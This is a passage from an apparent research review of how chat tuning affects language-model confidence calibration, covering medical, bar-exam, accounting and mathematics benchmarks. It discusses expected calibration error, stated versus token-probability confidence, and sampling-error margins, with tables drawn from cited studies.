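| Llama-3-8B | 9.45 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.99 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.42 | 7.0 | 6.7 |

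The researchers note that better-calibrated guides leave less remaining error. But the guides' calibration differs by 5 points and the remaining error by 1 point or less, so the choice of guide makes little practical difference. These results show that GPT-4o is overconfident on MedMCQA and that the problem is largely correctable. How much of the overconfidence came from chat tuning can't be determined from them, because that requires comparing GPT-4o with its own base model rather than with a small, unrelated one.

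The DACA paper also tests ignoring answers below a confidence threshold, the use that matters most to a doctor or student. At every threshold tested, from just above 0.5 to 0.95, the answers that passed were more accurate after correction. Most of this gain probably comes from stricter selection, because fewer answers pass after correction and those that do are the ones the model already ranked highest.

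## Bar-exam, accounting and finance questions, 2022 to 2026

Researchers have published much less on calibration in law and finance than in medicine. Some medical studies report a base model's calibration error, which allows at least a rough estimate of the gap between base and chat-tuned models. The calibration figures found for legal, accounting and finance questions all come from chat-tuned models, so they can't be used to estimate that gap.

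The search for comparisons of base and chat-tuned models consisted of only three arXiv queries, on calibration error by MMLU subject, confidence on Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) questions, and calibration in law. It did not cover LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, or FinQA and FinanceBench, two sets of questions about company reports. Comparisons may exist for any of these benchmarks.

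### Law and accounting within MMLU

Papers usually publish only the average expected calibration error (ECE) across MMLU's 57 subjects, although anyone with an open-weight base model and its chat-tuned version can calculate it for each subject. In the DACA paper, Luo and colleagues report average ECEs of 12.9 points for the chat-tuned Llama-3-70B, 16.4 for Qwen3-8B and 23.7 for Gemma-3-12B, with no separate figures for law, accounting or econometrics. Their reliability diagrams compare four base models with their chat-tuned versions, also on MMLU as a whole. Splitting those results by subject should need no new experiment.

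*Thermometer* (2024), which trains an auxiliary model to predict a suitable temperature for a new task, plots one point per MMLU subject for three sizes of Llama-2-Chat. The plot includes only chat-tuned models, so it can't show how they compare with base models. The same is true of He and colleagues' figures for Llama-2-Chat 70B (31 points in Professional Law, 20 in Professional Accounting and 15 in Professional Medicine).

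Another problem is that the letter with the highest probability may not be the answer the model would write. *Beyond Probabilities* (2024) compared the two for Mistral-7B.

| MMLU subject | Questions scored | Both methods give the same option | Accuracy by letter probability | Accuracy of written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional Law | 1,508 | 36% | 30% | 39% |
| Professional Accounting | 268 | 38% | 34% | 46% |
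| Econometrics | 113 | 43% | 28% | 41% |
| Professional Medicine | 268 | 42% | 42% | 56% |

The two methods disagreed on more than half the questions in all four subjects, and slightly more often in law and accounting than in medicine. An ECE calculated from these letter probabilities would mostly measure the model's confidence in answers its users would never see. Mistral-7B is a small model, and stronger ones may be more consistent.

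### How far chance can move a subject's ECE

Some MMLU subjects are short, and econometrics has only 114 test questions. To see what this means for calibration, suppose that a chat-tuned model is overconfident in every bin. Its ECE then equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, and most of the uncertainty comes from the accuracy. If the model answers a share $a$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error is about

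$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

If a model answers 60% of the 282 accounting questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 282), or 0.029. The 95% margin is about twice that, so a measured ECE of 0.20 would be compatible with a true value from 0.14 to 0.26. The same calculation, still assuming 60% accuracy, gives these margins for other subjects.

| MMLU subject | Questions | 95% margin on the ECE, in points |
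|---|---|---|
| Professional Law | 1,534 | ±2.5 |
| Professional Accounting | 282 | ±5.7 |
| Professional Medicine | 272 | ±5.8 |
| Econometrics | 114 | ±9.0 |

The margin of error on a difference between two subjects is wider still, because both figures are uncertain. It is about 6 points for law and accounting, so chance is unlikely to explain the 11-point difference in Llama-2-Chat 70B's errors. It is about 8 points for accounting and medicine, so the 5-point difference there could easily be due to chance.

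Comparing two models on the same questions is more precise than testing them on different ones, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong add noise to the difference in accuracy. If these make up 20% of the test and both models are overconfident at every confidence level, the difference between their calibration errors has a standard error of about √(0.20/n), where n is the number of questions. The margin is then ±2.2 percentage points in law and ±5.2 in accounting, so Professional Law has enough questions to detect a difference as large as the medical studies found.

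Chance inflates a well-calibrated base model's ECE on a short test, which complicates comparing it with a chat-tuned model. If answers were spread evenly over eight bins, the inflation would be about 0.02 in law, 0.06 in accounting and 0.09 in econometrics. Chance inflates the ECE of a strongly overconfident chat-tuned model much less, because chance deviations in its bins sometimes add to the error and sometimes reduce it.

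Subtracting one ECE from the other therefore tends to understate the gap on a short test. Suppose the base model is perfectly calibrated and the chat-tuned model's ECE is 0.15 in all three subjects. The measured gap would be about 0.13 in law, 0.09 in accounting and 0.06 in econometrics. These differences would come only from the number of questions, but a reader might conclude that tuning does the most harm in law. The effect is smaller if the base model's answers bunch at high confidence, but a fair comparison should still use equal numbers of questions or subtract an estimate of the inflation.

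The DACA results may include some of this inflation. With a temperature fitted on solved questions, the chat-tuned Llama-3-70B still had an average ECE of 8.4 points over the 57 MMLU subjects, compared with 3.6 on the much larger MedMCQA set. Chance variation in the test questions is probably only part of the explanation, because Luo and colleagues also had few solved questions per subject for choosing the temperature.

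### Bar-exam questions

The Multistate Bar Examination has 200 multiple-choice questions, 25 from each of seven areas of law and 25 experimental ones. Most questions describe a fictional dispute and mix relevant facts with others meant to distract. In a public sample, a train hit a man's car at an unguarded crossing. The railroad wants to call a resident who did not see the accident but has lived nearby for 15 years. She will say that the train always sounds its whistle, and the test-taker must decide whether the court can admit her testimony.

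Two of the options are "no" and two are "yes", each with a different reason. The reason given in one wrong option is that she has no personal knowledge of the accident. This is true but doesn't decide the question, because the law allows evidence of a routine practice. A candidate has to get both the ruling and the reason right. More than one option may contain a true statement, in which case the candidate has to choose the best one.

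Close distractors like these lead a well-calibrated model to split its probability between two letters, and sharpening worsens calibration a lot in such cases. Suppose the true chances of four options are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Doubling the model's scores raises its confidence in the first option to 0.69, which is 19 points too high. On an easier question, where the top option has a true chance of 0.9 and the others split the rest equally, the same change adds only about 10 points. The calibration gap could therefore be larger on bar questions than on easier ones, even if tuning changed the model's scores in the same way on both.

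In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz gave a complete practice bar exam to OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a chat-tuned model in the GPT-3.5 series (*GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, 2022). They bought the exam from the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which designs the real one. They did not test code-davinci-002, the base model for text-davinci-003, so the result covers only a chat-tuned model.

They tried seven kinds of prompt, some asking for one answer, others for an explanation or a backup answer. Asking the model to rank its top three choices worked best. The table shows how often the right answer was the model's first choice, in its top two, and in its top three, averaged over 41 runs with different settings. The first column of figures gives the average score of human candidates.

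| Area of law | Human candidates | Model's first choice | Model's top two | Model's top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional law | 72% | 49% | 67% | 87% |
| Torts | 71% | 62% | 72% | 93% |
| Criminal law and procedure | 71% | 35% | 62% | 86% |
| Contracts | 70% | 45% | 77% | 86% |
| Evidence | 65% | 63% | 84% | 98% |
| Real property | 65% | 45% | 72% | 85% |
| Civil procedure | 59% | 52% | 63% | 79% |
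| Average | 68% | 50% | 71% | 88% |

Ranking the four options at random would put the correct answer first on 25% of questions, in the top two on 50% and in the top three on 75%. The model's second choice was correct on 21% of all questions, or 42% of those where its first choice was wrong. A random pick from the three remaining options would have been correct on 33% of those same questions.

Bommarito and Katz argue that if the model lacked knowledge of an area, its ranking of the answers would have little relation to the right one. Since the second or third choice was often correct, they suggest that confusing questions may have caused many of the errors. But partial knowledge would produce a similar pattern. If a model could always rule out one wrong option and guessed among the other three, the right answer would be its first choice 33% of the time, in its top two 67% of the time and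 in its top three 100% of the time. The results in criminal law (35%, 62% and 86%) look like those of a model that can often, but not always, rule out a wrong option.

The differences between areas are also uncertain, because each area has 25 questions, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of 10 points. The 41 runs used the same exam, so they show how much the settings matter but not how well the model would do on other questions.

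A ranking contains no probabilities, so these results don't give an ECE or show whether the model's confidence was too high. The model could have ranked the options in the same order with a confidence of 0.30 or 0.99 in its first choice. The results do show that a tuned model retained some information about its second-best answers, as Plaut and colleagues later found for confidence in general.

When Bommarito and Katz raised the sampling temperature from 0, where the model always gives its most likely reply, to 1, where it draws replies according to their probabilities, the average score barely changed (49.9% and 49.8%). If the model had given its four choices probabilities of 0.50, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.12 on every question, matching how often each was right, random draws would have found the right answer only about 34% of the time. The steady score suggests that the model was overconfident,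 putting nearly all its probability on its first choice although that choice was right only half the time.

This is weak evidence, however. Some runs excluded unlikely tokens or kept the most probable of several replies, which reduces the effect of sampling. A model that was certain of the correct answer on a third of the questions and spread its probability equally across the options on the rest would also score 50% at both temperatures.

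GPT-4's much better bar result does not measure confidence, and the model's ranking among candidates is disputed. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes a reanalysis by Martinez, who put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of July candidates, below the original claim of nearly the 90th. Among qualified lawyers, it was at the 45th percentile overall and the 15th on the written parts, so the multiple-choice score overstates its wider legal ability.

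### Questions about court cases

In the largest of these legal studies, *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked four chat-tuned models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama-2-13B-chat) about real US federal cases. They drew 5,000 cases each from the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, and ran more than 800,000 queries. Most questions ask for an open answer, such as a judge's name, but some allow only two replies, such as "affirm" or "reverse".

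The questions included whether a case exists, which court decided it, who wrote the majority opinion, whether the court affirmed or reversed the lower court's decision, and whether two cases agree. The researchers checked the answers against legal databases. They used two prompts, one with no examples and one with three.

The researchers could not get probabilities from three of the models, so they estimated confidence by sampling. They first recorded each model's most likely answer, then asked the same question ten more times at a temperature of 1. They used the share of the ten replies that matched the first answer as the model's confidence in that answer. If a model named Justice Story as the author and repeated that name in seven of the ten replies, its confidence was 0.7.

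This measure is coarse, since an answer with a true probability of 0.5 would typically receive an estimate between about 0.35 and 0.65. But these errors go in both directions and average out over thousands of cases, so they can't explain overconfidence across a whole task.

All four models were overconfident. The table pools the questions with checkable answers. Its last column shows the error after the researchers rescaled each model's confidence using a method similar to temperature scaling.

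| Chat-tuned model | ECE | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 0.057 | 0.049 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.099 | 0.051 |
| GPT-4 | 0.190 | 0.033 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.421 | 0.035 |

GPT-4 gave the fewest false answers of the four models, but it still answered 58% of the questions falsely and was worse calibrated than GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Dahl and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's mistakes are more likely to mislead users. The comparison can't show whether GPT-4's post-training caused this, because the models also differ in size, training text and knowledge of the law.

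PaLM 2's low calibration error is less impressive than it looks. When asked for the citations of appeals-court cases with no examples in the prompt, it was wrong essentially every time, yet its ECE was only 0.004. It almost never repeated its first answer when asked again, so its confidence was close to zero, like its accuracy. A user could detect the problem by asking again, but would still have no correct citation.

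Llama 2's high error comes partly from one task. With three examples in the prompt, it answered with almost complete consistency that none of the real cases existed, which gave an ECE of about 0.998. Without examples, its ECE on Supreme Court cases was 0.262. The examples included an invented case with the answer "no", so the result may reflect how Llama 2 interpreted the prompt more than its legal knowledge.

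Rescaling reduced Llama 2's overall calibration error to 0.035 by compressing all its confidence into the range from 0 to 0.3. Low confidence suits a model that was wrong on 88% of the questions, but no answer stands out as reliable. The other three models remained poorly calibrated between 0.2 and 0.4.

Dahl and colleagues also report worse calibration for lower courts, but their detailed figures are mixed. When asked who wrote the majority opinion, GPT-4 had an ECE of 0.443 for the Supreme Court, 0.349 for the appeals courts and 0.302 for the district courts. It was right more often on Supreme Court cases than on district court cases (about 20% against 8%), but it was also much more confident on average (roughly 0.64 against 0.38). The decline in calibration for lower courts was clearer when the question was which court had decided a case, but that question is trivial for the Supreme Court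 because the citation in the prompt reveals the answer.

The researchers count refusals as non-hallucinations because a model that declines to answer has not made anything up. Given three examples, GPT-4 refused to give a citation for 73% of district-court cases and gave a false one for 27%, leaving almost no correct citations. If the calibration analysis followed the same rule, it would count a consistent refusal as a confident success, and its ECE of 0.099 would not be comparable with an exam result.

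These results do provide a useful check on the estimates of sampling error above. One task asks in which year the Supreme Court overruled a case, and only 279 cases qualify. The standard error of GPT-4's ECE on it is 0.025, compared with about 0.006 on most tasks with 5,000 cases. The simple formula predicts 0.024 and 0.006 for a model that is right about 20% of the time. (The heading of the published calibration table gives 100 cases per court, but the standard errors fit 5,000.)

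The study could be extended to compare the chat version of Llama-2-13B with its base version, which Meta also publishes. The prompts with three examples would show the base model what form of answer to give. The sampling method works for any model that can generate text, and Dahl and colleagues have released a test set of their questions.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) had legal chat assistants rate their confidence from 1 to 10 and measured how often high confidence accompanied a wrong legal conclusion. The rate was 31.7% for Meta AI, 15.0% for Perplexity AI and 6.7% for ChatGPT. These rates are consistent with 19, 9 and 4 such errors in 60 cases. If that was the sample size, the difference between Perplexity AI and ChatGPT could be due to chance.

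The paper does not treat this rate as a formal measure of calibration. The rate depends on accuracy as well as confidence, because a model that makes fewer errors has fewer chances to make a confident one. All three assistants are finished products, and the study includes no base models.

### Accounting and finance questions

Accounting and finance exams mix questions about rules with questions that require calculation, often from figures in a table. If a company's revenue rose from $480 million to $540 million, growth was 12.5%. Dividing the increase by the later figure is a predictable mistake, so an examiner can offer the result, 11.1%, as a wrong answer choice. A model can also do the arithmetic correctly but get the wrong answer because it took a number from the wrong row or year.

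These errors are hard to detect from the probability of the final answer. A model that miscalculates the increase as $70 million in its working may then give the resulting growth rate of 14.6% with near-certainty, because that rate follows from what it has already written. If a calculation has four steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, the whole answer is right only about 81% of the time. A confidence estimate based on the last step alone would be about 14 points too high.

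Restricting the answer to a single letter avoids this problem, but the option probabilities then measure how well the model can predict the result of a calculation it has had no chance to write out.

Chat-tuned models' accuracy varies widely between accounting subjects. *Large Language Models Acing Chartered Accountancy* (2025) tested six of them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on the Indian chartered accountancy exams. Their scores at the intermediate level fell in these ranges.

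| Subject | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing and ethics | 67% | 93% |
| Financial and strategic management | 56% | 75% |
| Corporate law | 47% | 73% |
| Advanced accounting | 33% | 47% |
| Cost and management accounting | 20% | 47% |
| Taxation | 20% | 40% |

GPT-4o scored 87% in auditing and ethics but only 20% in both taxation and cost accounting. If its average confidence were 0.85 in all three subjects (a hypothetical figure), it would be close to calibrated in the first and overconfident by 65 points in the other two, a difference that a single ECE for "accounting" could hide. The low scores probably have causes besides calculation, since taxation also requires detailed knowledge of Indian rules. The pattern of scores suggests that most subjects had about 15 questions, so one more right answer would raise a score by nearly 7 points.

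The closest calibration results for calculation questions come from mathematics. Luo and colleagues tested chat-tuned Qwen models on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems, using the probabilities the models assigned to the answer letters.

| Chat-tuned model | Uncorrected ECE, in points | ECE after DACA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8 | 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.2 | 3.7 |
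| Qwen2.5-72B | 30.7 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 15.2 | 7.5 |

All five models were poorly calibrated before correction, and the largest was worse than the 32-billion-parameter version. The model specialised in mathematics had less than half the calibration error of the general model of the same size, possibly because it was more accurate, less confident or both. The first row needs some caution because its 30-point fall in ECE is hard to reconcile with the model's published Brier score, which barely changes (0.219 before correction and 0.218 after).

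Scaling with a single temperature removed most of the calibration error in the general models on MathQA, so their overconfidence was largely uniform. Chat-tuned models would probably show a similar pattern on short financial calculations with lettered answer choices. But MathQA's problems do not require finding figures in a long company report, and the published table omits calibration errors for the base models.

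*STEER-ME* (2025), a benchmark of microeconomic reasoning, defines expected calibration error (ECE), a Brier score and the average probability that a model gives to the right option. The last is the accuracy the model would be expected to achieve if it sampled its answers from those probabilities. Microeconomics overlaps with parts of finance exams, but it doesn't cover accounting rules or company reports.

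A search found no study of language models' confidence on CFA exam questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study of commercial models on other tasks, found that the models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest. If the same holds for accountancy exams, chat-tuned models should be most overconfident in subjects such as taxation and cost accounting, and may be underconfident in auditing.

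## Stated confidence and free-response answers

Nearly all the calibration gaps measured so far are calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to answer letters, which chat assistant users never see. Someone who asks about a drug interaction, for example, offers no lettered options and gets a few sentences back. Even on exam questions, the most probable letter may differ from the answer the model writes, as happened with Mistral-7B in law, accounting and medicine.

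Researchers have two main ways to estimate confidence in a written answer without looking at the model's probabilities. They can ask the model how sure it is, or they can ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives the same answer. Repeating the question works for both base and chat-tuned models, but asking for a rating works mainly for chat-tuned models, because a base model may continue the text instead of rating its answer.

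### Asking the model how sure it is

When a chat-tuned model writes that it is 90% confident, it generates that number as text, like the rest of its reply. The number need not match the probability the model assigned to its answer, so post-training can distort one without changing the other. There is some reason to expect distortion, since Leng and colleagues found that reward models score a response higher with a high confidence figure than with a low one.

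The early study *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of getting confidence estimates from preference-trained models such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude. It used trivia questions (TriviaQA), science questions (SciQ) and questions that invite popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, and it often halved the expected calibration error (ECE).

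This compares two measures on the same tuned models, so it doesn't show that preference training doesn't harm stated confidence. None of the question sets is a professional exam.

### Stated confidence against letter probabilities in medicine

On medical questions the order is usually reversed. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine chat-tuned models on 2,522 US licensing questions from MedQA. Each model had to reply in a fixed format with a letter and then a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers also recorded the probability of that letter, without rescaling the letters' probabilities to sum to 1, so both measures describe the same answer.

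Every model typically gave a confidence between 90% and 100%, usually a multiple of five, and the figures were almost as high for wrong answers as for right ones. GPT-3.5 gave at least 98% confidence for 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones.

The table shows how well each measure separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance). The last two columns give accuracy for answers above and below the letter-probability threshold that best separated right from wrong.

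| Chat-tuned model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, letter probability | Right above the threshold | Right below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Gemma 2-27b | 0.56 | 0.76 | 85% | 47% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |

Letter probability did better for all nine models. The researchers chose each threshold on the same questions they used to report the results, which makes the last two columns look slightly better than they should, but the differences are too large for that to matter much.

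These probabilities rank answers well, but they can't be read as the percentage chance that an answer is right. GPT-4's probabilities were so close to 1 that the useful differences between them were fractions of a percent. Its best threshold rounds to 100%, and only 57% of the answers below it were right. Plaut and colleagues had found the same combination of poor calibration and useful ranking on general questions.

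Stated confidence and letter probabilities both overestimated accuracy. Bentegeac and colleagues calculated an adaptive calibration error, which resembles ECE but adjusts its bins to the distribution of confidence scores. It exceeded 40 points for Phi-3-Mini and was below 10 for GPT-4o. The error was almost always lower with letter probabilities, though some of the larger models did better with stated confidence.

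That exception is less impressive than it sounds, because a low error on stated confidence may mean only that the number a model states most often happens to be close to its accuracy. GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, so if it had given its confidence as 90% every time, its calibration error would have been one point and its AUROC 0.5. Phi-3-Mini answered 56.5% correctly, so if it had done the same, its error would have been 33.5 points.

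The ranking advantage also held on Indian, Chinese, Taiwanese and French medical exams. It was much smaller for small models on the mainland Chinese questions, where letter probabilities gave Phi-3-Mini an AUROC of 0.56 and Llama 3.1-8b an AUROC of 0.59. The researchers suggest that these models had seen too little Chinese text. When a model knows a language poorly, users have more need of a warning that an answer may be wrong, but its probabilities can stop being useful for this.

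### Open-weight models on MedMCQA

In the SupportCal tests, Luo and colleagues also asked their 12 chat-tuned models for an answer and a stated confidence. In a variant, they sampled five such replies to each question and combined the confidence figures. The table gives ECE on MedMCQA, in points.

| Chat-tuned model | Option probabilities | Stated confidence, one reply | Stated confidence, five replies |
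|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 23.1 | 28.5 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3 | 26.1 | 21.8 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 33.7 | 49.9 | 39.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.2 | 52.9 | 42.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 50.4 | 53.6 | 43.4 |
| Mean of all 12 | 31.9 | 38.3 | 29.7 |

Stated confidence from one reply was worse calibrated than option probabilities for 11 of the 12 models. For Qwen2.5-14B, it was better calibrated by about a point. Combining five replies brought the mean calibration error of stated confidence slightly below that of uncorrected option probabilities. Both means were still far above the 5.1 points that option probabilities reached after SupportCal's temperature correction.

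On MathQA, a set of math word problems, asking models to state their confidence worsened calibration even more. The mean ECE over seven models was 26.4 points with option probabilities and 52.2 with stated confidence. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, ECE rose from 13.1 to 60.2. If that model was overconfident throughout, fewer than 40% of its answers in the stated-confidence format were correct. The required reply format may have lowered its accuracy as well as inflating its confidence, and the published figures don't separate these effects. Stated confidence may also be poorly calibrated on finance exams, where many questions need a calculation.

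These medical results don't refute the findings of Tian and colleagues, who tested large commercial models, mostly on general facts. Most of the models in SupportCal have between 4 and 14 billion parameters and answered lettered exam questions. Either the difference in models or the difference in questions could change the outcome.

### Newer commercial models

Calibration errors appear much smaller for recent commercial models. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. They told each model to act as an experienced physician and explain its answer before choosing a letter. In a second prompt, they showed the model the answer and asked it to rate its certainty from 0 ("definitely uncertain") to 100 ("definitely certain").

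The table gives their results averaged over the specialties, with ECE in points. For comparison, the last column uses each model's accuracy to calculate the ECE it would have had if it had stated a confidence of 100 for every answer.

| Chat-tuned model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE if it always stated 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 | 8.9 |
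| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 | 14.3 |

Gemini 2.5's error was almost exactly what it would have been if the model had always claimed to be certain. Boie and colleagues found it overconfident, so it probably stated a confidence near 100 on nearly every question, which would give a user almost no warning of a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5's error was about half what it would have been if that model had always claimed certainty, so it must have stated lower confidence fairly often.

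Comparison with constant certainty also weakens the paper's conclusion that larger models in the GPT-5 series assess themselves better. GPT-5's error was 71% of what constant certainty would produce, and GPT-5-nano's was 60%, so GPT-5's lower ECE may come entirely from its higher accuracy.

The same caution applies to comparing measures. GPT-4o had an error of 12.7 points with stated confidence here, against 21.2 with option probabilities on MedMCQA in the DACA paper, but better answers could account for much of the improvement. In the DACA test, GPT-4o had to reply with a letter alone, and if it was overconfident throughout, an ECE of 21.2 means it was right on at most about 79% of the questions. When it could write an explanation first, it was right on 85.7%.

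The average error over the six models ranged from 4.1 points for skin conditions, the specialty with the highest accuracy, to 14.1 for social and preventive medicine, the specialty with the lowest. Each specialty had only 100 questions, so a single model's accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the measured gap between the best and worst of the 20 specialties will tend to be larger than the true gap.

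A small Polish test allows a closer look at how the models use the scale. Jaworski, Dolata and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o*, gave the two models 120 questions from the national specialist exam in gastroenterology and asked for a confidence from 0 to 10. Both averaged 9.4. Their accuracy was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 86.7% for GPT-5, so on this crude check they were overconfident by about 9 and 7 points. (Two of the questions had no valid answer because the examiners had withdrawn them, and the researchers counted both as errors.)

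GPT-5 rated its confidence 9 or 10 on 107 questions and was right on 97 of them, or 91%. On the other 13, counted from the published list of answers, it was right on seven. When GPT-5 gives an 8, its chance of being right therefore seems closer to 50% than to 80%. Thirteen answers are a small sample, but they suggest that a low rating can be a useful signal even when the scale as a whole is badly calibrated.

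None of these medical studies asked a base model for its confidence, so they can't show how much chat tuning changed it.

### Counting answers that mean the same

Free-response questions need a different method because the same answer can take many forms. A model might call a condition a heart attack in 20 replies, a myocardial infarction in 12 and an acute MI in 3. No single wording is very likely, but all 35 replies mean the same thing.

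Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, measure confidence in the meaning. For each question they:

1. put five solved examples in the prompt and sample 50 replies at a temperature of 1;
2. reduce each reply to a short answer, with simple text rules for most of the mathematics and another language model, Qwen3-14B, for the rest;
3. group the answers that mean the same, again using Qwen3-14B where the questions are not mathematical;
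4. take the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the replies as the confidence.

If the 35 replies above came from a sample of 50, the model's answer would be "heart attack", with a confidence of 0.70. When the true share is 0.70, an estimate from 50 replies has a standard error of about 0.065, which is smaller than it would be with the ten replies that Dahl and colleagues used for court cases. To compare confidence with accuracy, the researchers use a smoothed form of ECE that averages over neighbouring confidence levels instead of fixed bins.

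### Why pretraining might calibrate meanings

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next token, and it isn't obvious why this should calibrate the meaning of a whole reply. The explanation that Nakkiran and colleagues offer extends the argument about log loss. Suppose that on questions where the largest group has a 70% share, the model's answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its loss by making every reply in that group less likely. In general, it can change the probability of each reply $z$ to

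$$\tilde p(z) \propto p(z)\, e^{\lambda(c)\,\mathbf{1}[z \in G]}$$

where $G$ is the largest group, $c$ is its share and $\lambda(c)$ is an adjustment that may differ for each level of confidence. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[z \in G]$ is 1 for replies in the group and 0 for all others. In the example, multiplying the group's probabilities by 0.64 and rescaling brings its share from 0.70 to 0.60, and lowers the average loss on these questions by about 0.023.

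The researchers prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. This result is stronger than the one Kalai and colleagues obtained with a single factor for all prompts. Because the adjustment can depend on the model's confidence, the result covers every confidence level rather than just one threshold.

The rest of the argument is less secure. It assumes that pretraining makes any improvement that is easy for the network to learn, which is plausible but unproven. The network also writes one token at a time. A reply that starts with "The" could go on to name any condition, so to make heart-attack replies less likely from the start, the network must be able to predict roughly what its reply will say before it writes the first word.

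This implies that a base model should be calibrated on questions where it can predict the spread of its own answers, and the researchers could test this without an answer key. On school mathematics problems, they trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to predict that spread from the question alone. Where the add-on predicted well, the base model was generally well calibrated. The add-ons predicted poorly when the models reasoned in writing, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

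### What chat tuning and written reasoning change

Nakkiran and colleagues then ran more than 650 tests on base and chat-tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. They used two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems), and two sets of general factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for the mathematics problems only, after reasoning step by step.

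| Model and style of answer | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Base model, short phrase or full sentence | Well calibrated on all four sets |
| Base model, step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident on mathematics |
| Chat-tuned model, short phrase or full sentence | Often miscalibrated, typically overconfident |
| Chat-tuned model, step-by-step reasoning | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

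The base models were well calibrated, and their calibration did not depend noticeably on their size or accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger base models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The results may differ because small models handle the lettered format badly, which matters less when they can answer in their own words.

A model can look underconfident after step-by-step reasoning because the measure takes its confidence to be the share of attempts that give the most common answer. In the earlier example of a four-step calculation, about 81% of a model's attempts reach the right result. The other 19% go wrong in different places and give many different results. The most common result is therefore almost certain to be correct, but its share is only 0.81, so the model looks underconfident by nearly 19 points.

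Someone who asks only once gets one of those attempts, not the most common answer among 50. In this example a single reply is right 81% of the time, exactly as expected from the share. The base models' underconfidence on mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust one worked solution.

The researchers also tested three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version with instruction tuning alone were fairly well calibrated, but a version that also went through direct preference optimisation (DPO) was clearly miscalibrated. An earlier study by He and colleagues found the same order in a Mistral 7B sequence on questions with lettered options. The theory's explanation is that instruction tuning normally keeps the log loss of pretraining, while DPO replaces it with a different objective. Zhu and colleagues' tests of instruction tuning showed that keeping the log loss is not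 enough to preserve calibration when developers train repeatedly on a small dataset.

### Training stages on TriviaQA

*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the calibration of base and chat-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 on TriviaQA. All the chat-tuned models were worse calibrated than their base models. OLMo 2's developers publish the weights after each training stage, and the intermediate versions were also worse calibrated than the base model. The researchers conclude that every post-training method used on OLMo 2 harms calibration.

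Each version of OLMo 2 includes the effects of all earlier training stages, so a poor calibration curve for a late version doesn't show that the last stage made calibration worse.

The measure is also different. Tan and colleagues take the average probability of the tokens in a reply:

$$c(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ is a reply of $T$ tokens. Such an average mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Suppose a chat-tuned model replies "The capital of Australia is Sydney", giving each of the first five words a probability of 0.98 and "Sydney", the only word that determines whether the answer is correct, 0.50. If each word is one token, the model's confidence is 0.90. A base model less certain of the opening words would get a lower average even if it gave "Sydney" the same probability. This could account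 for some of the base model's better calibration, much as uncertainty about format made He and colleagues' base models look underconfident.

Evidence from medicine is consistent with this. When Bentegeac and colleagues used the probability of the whole reply instead of the answer letter alone, Llama 3.1-70b's AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.77.

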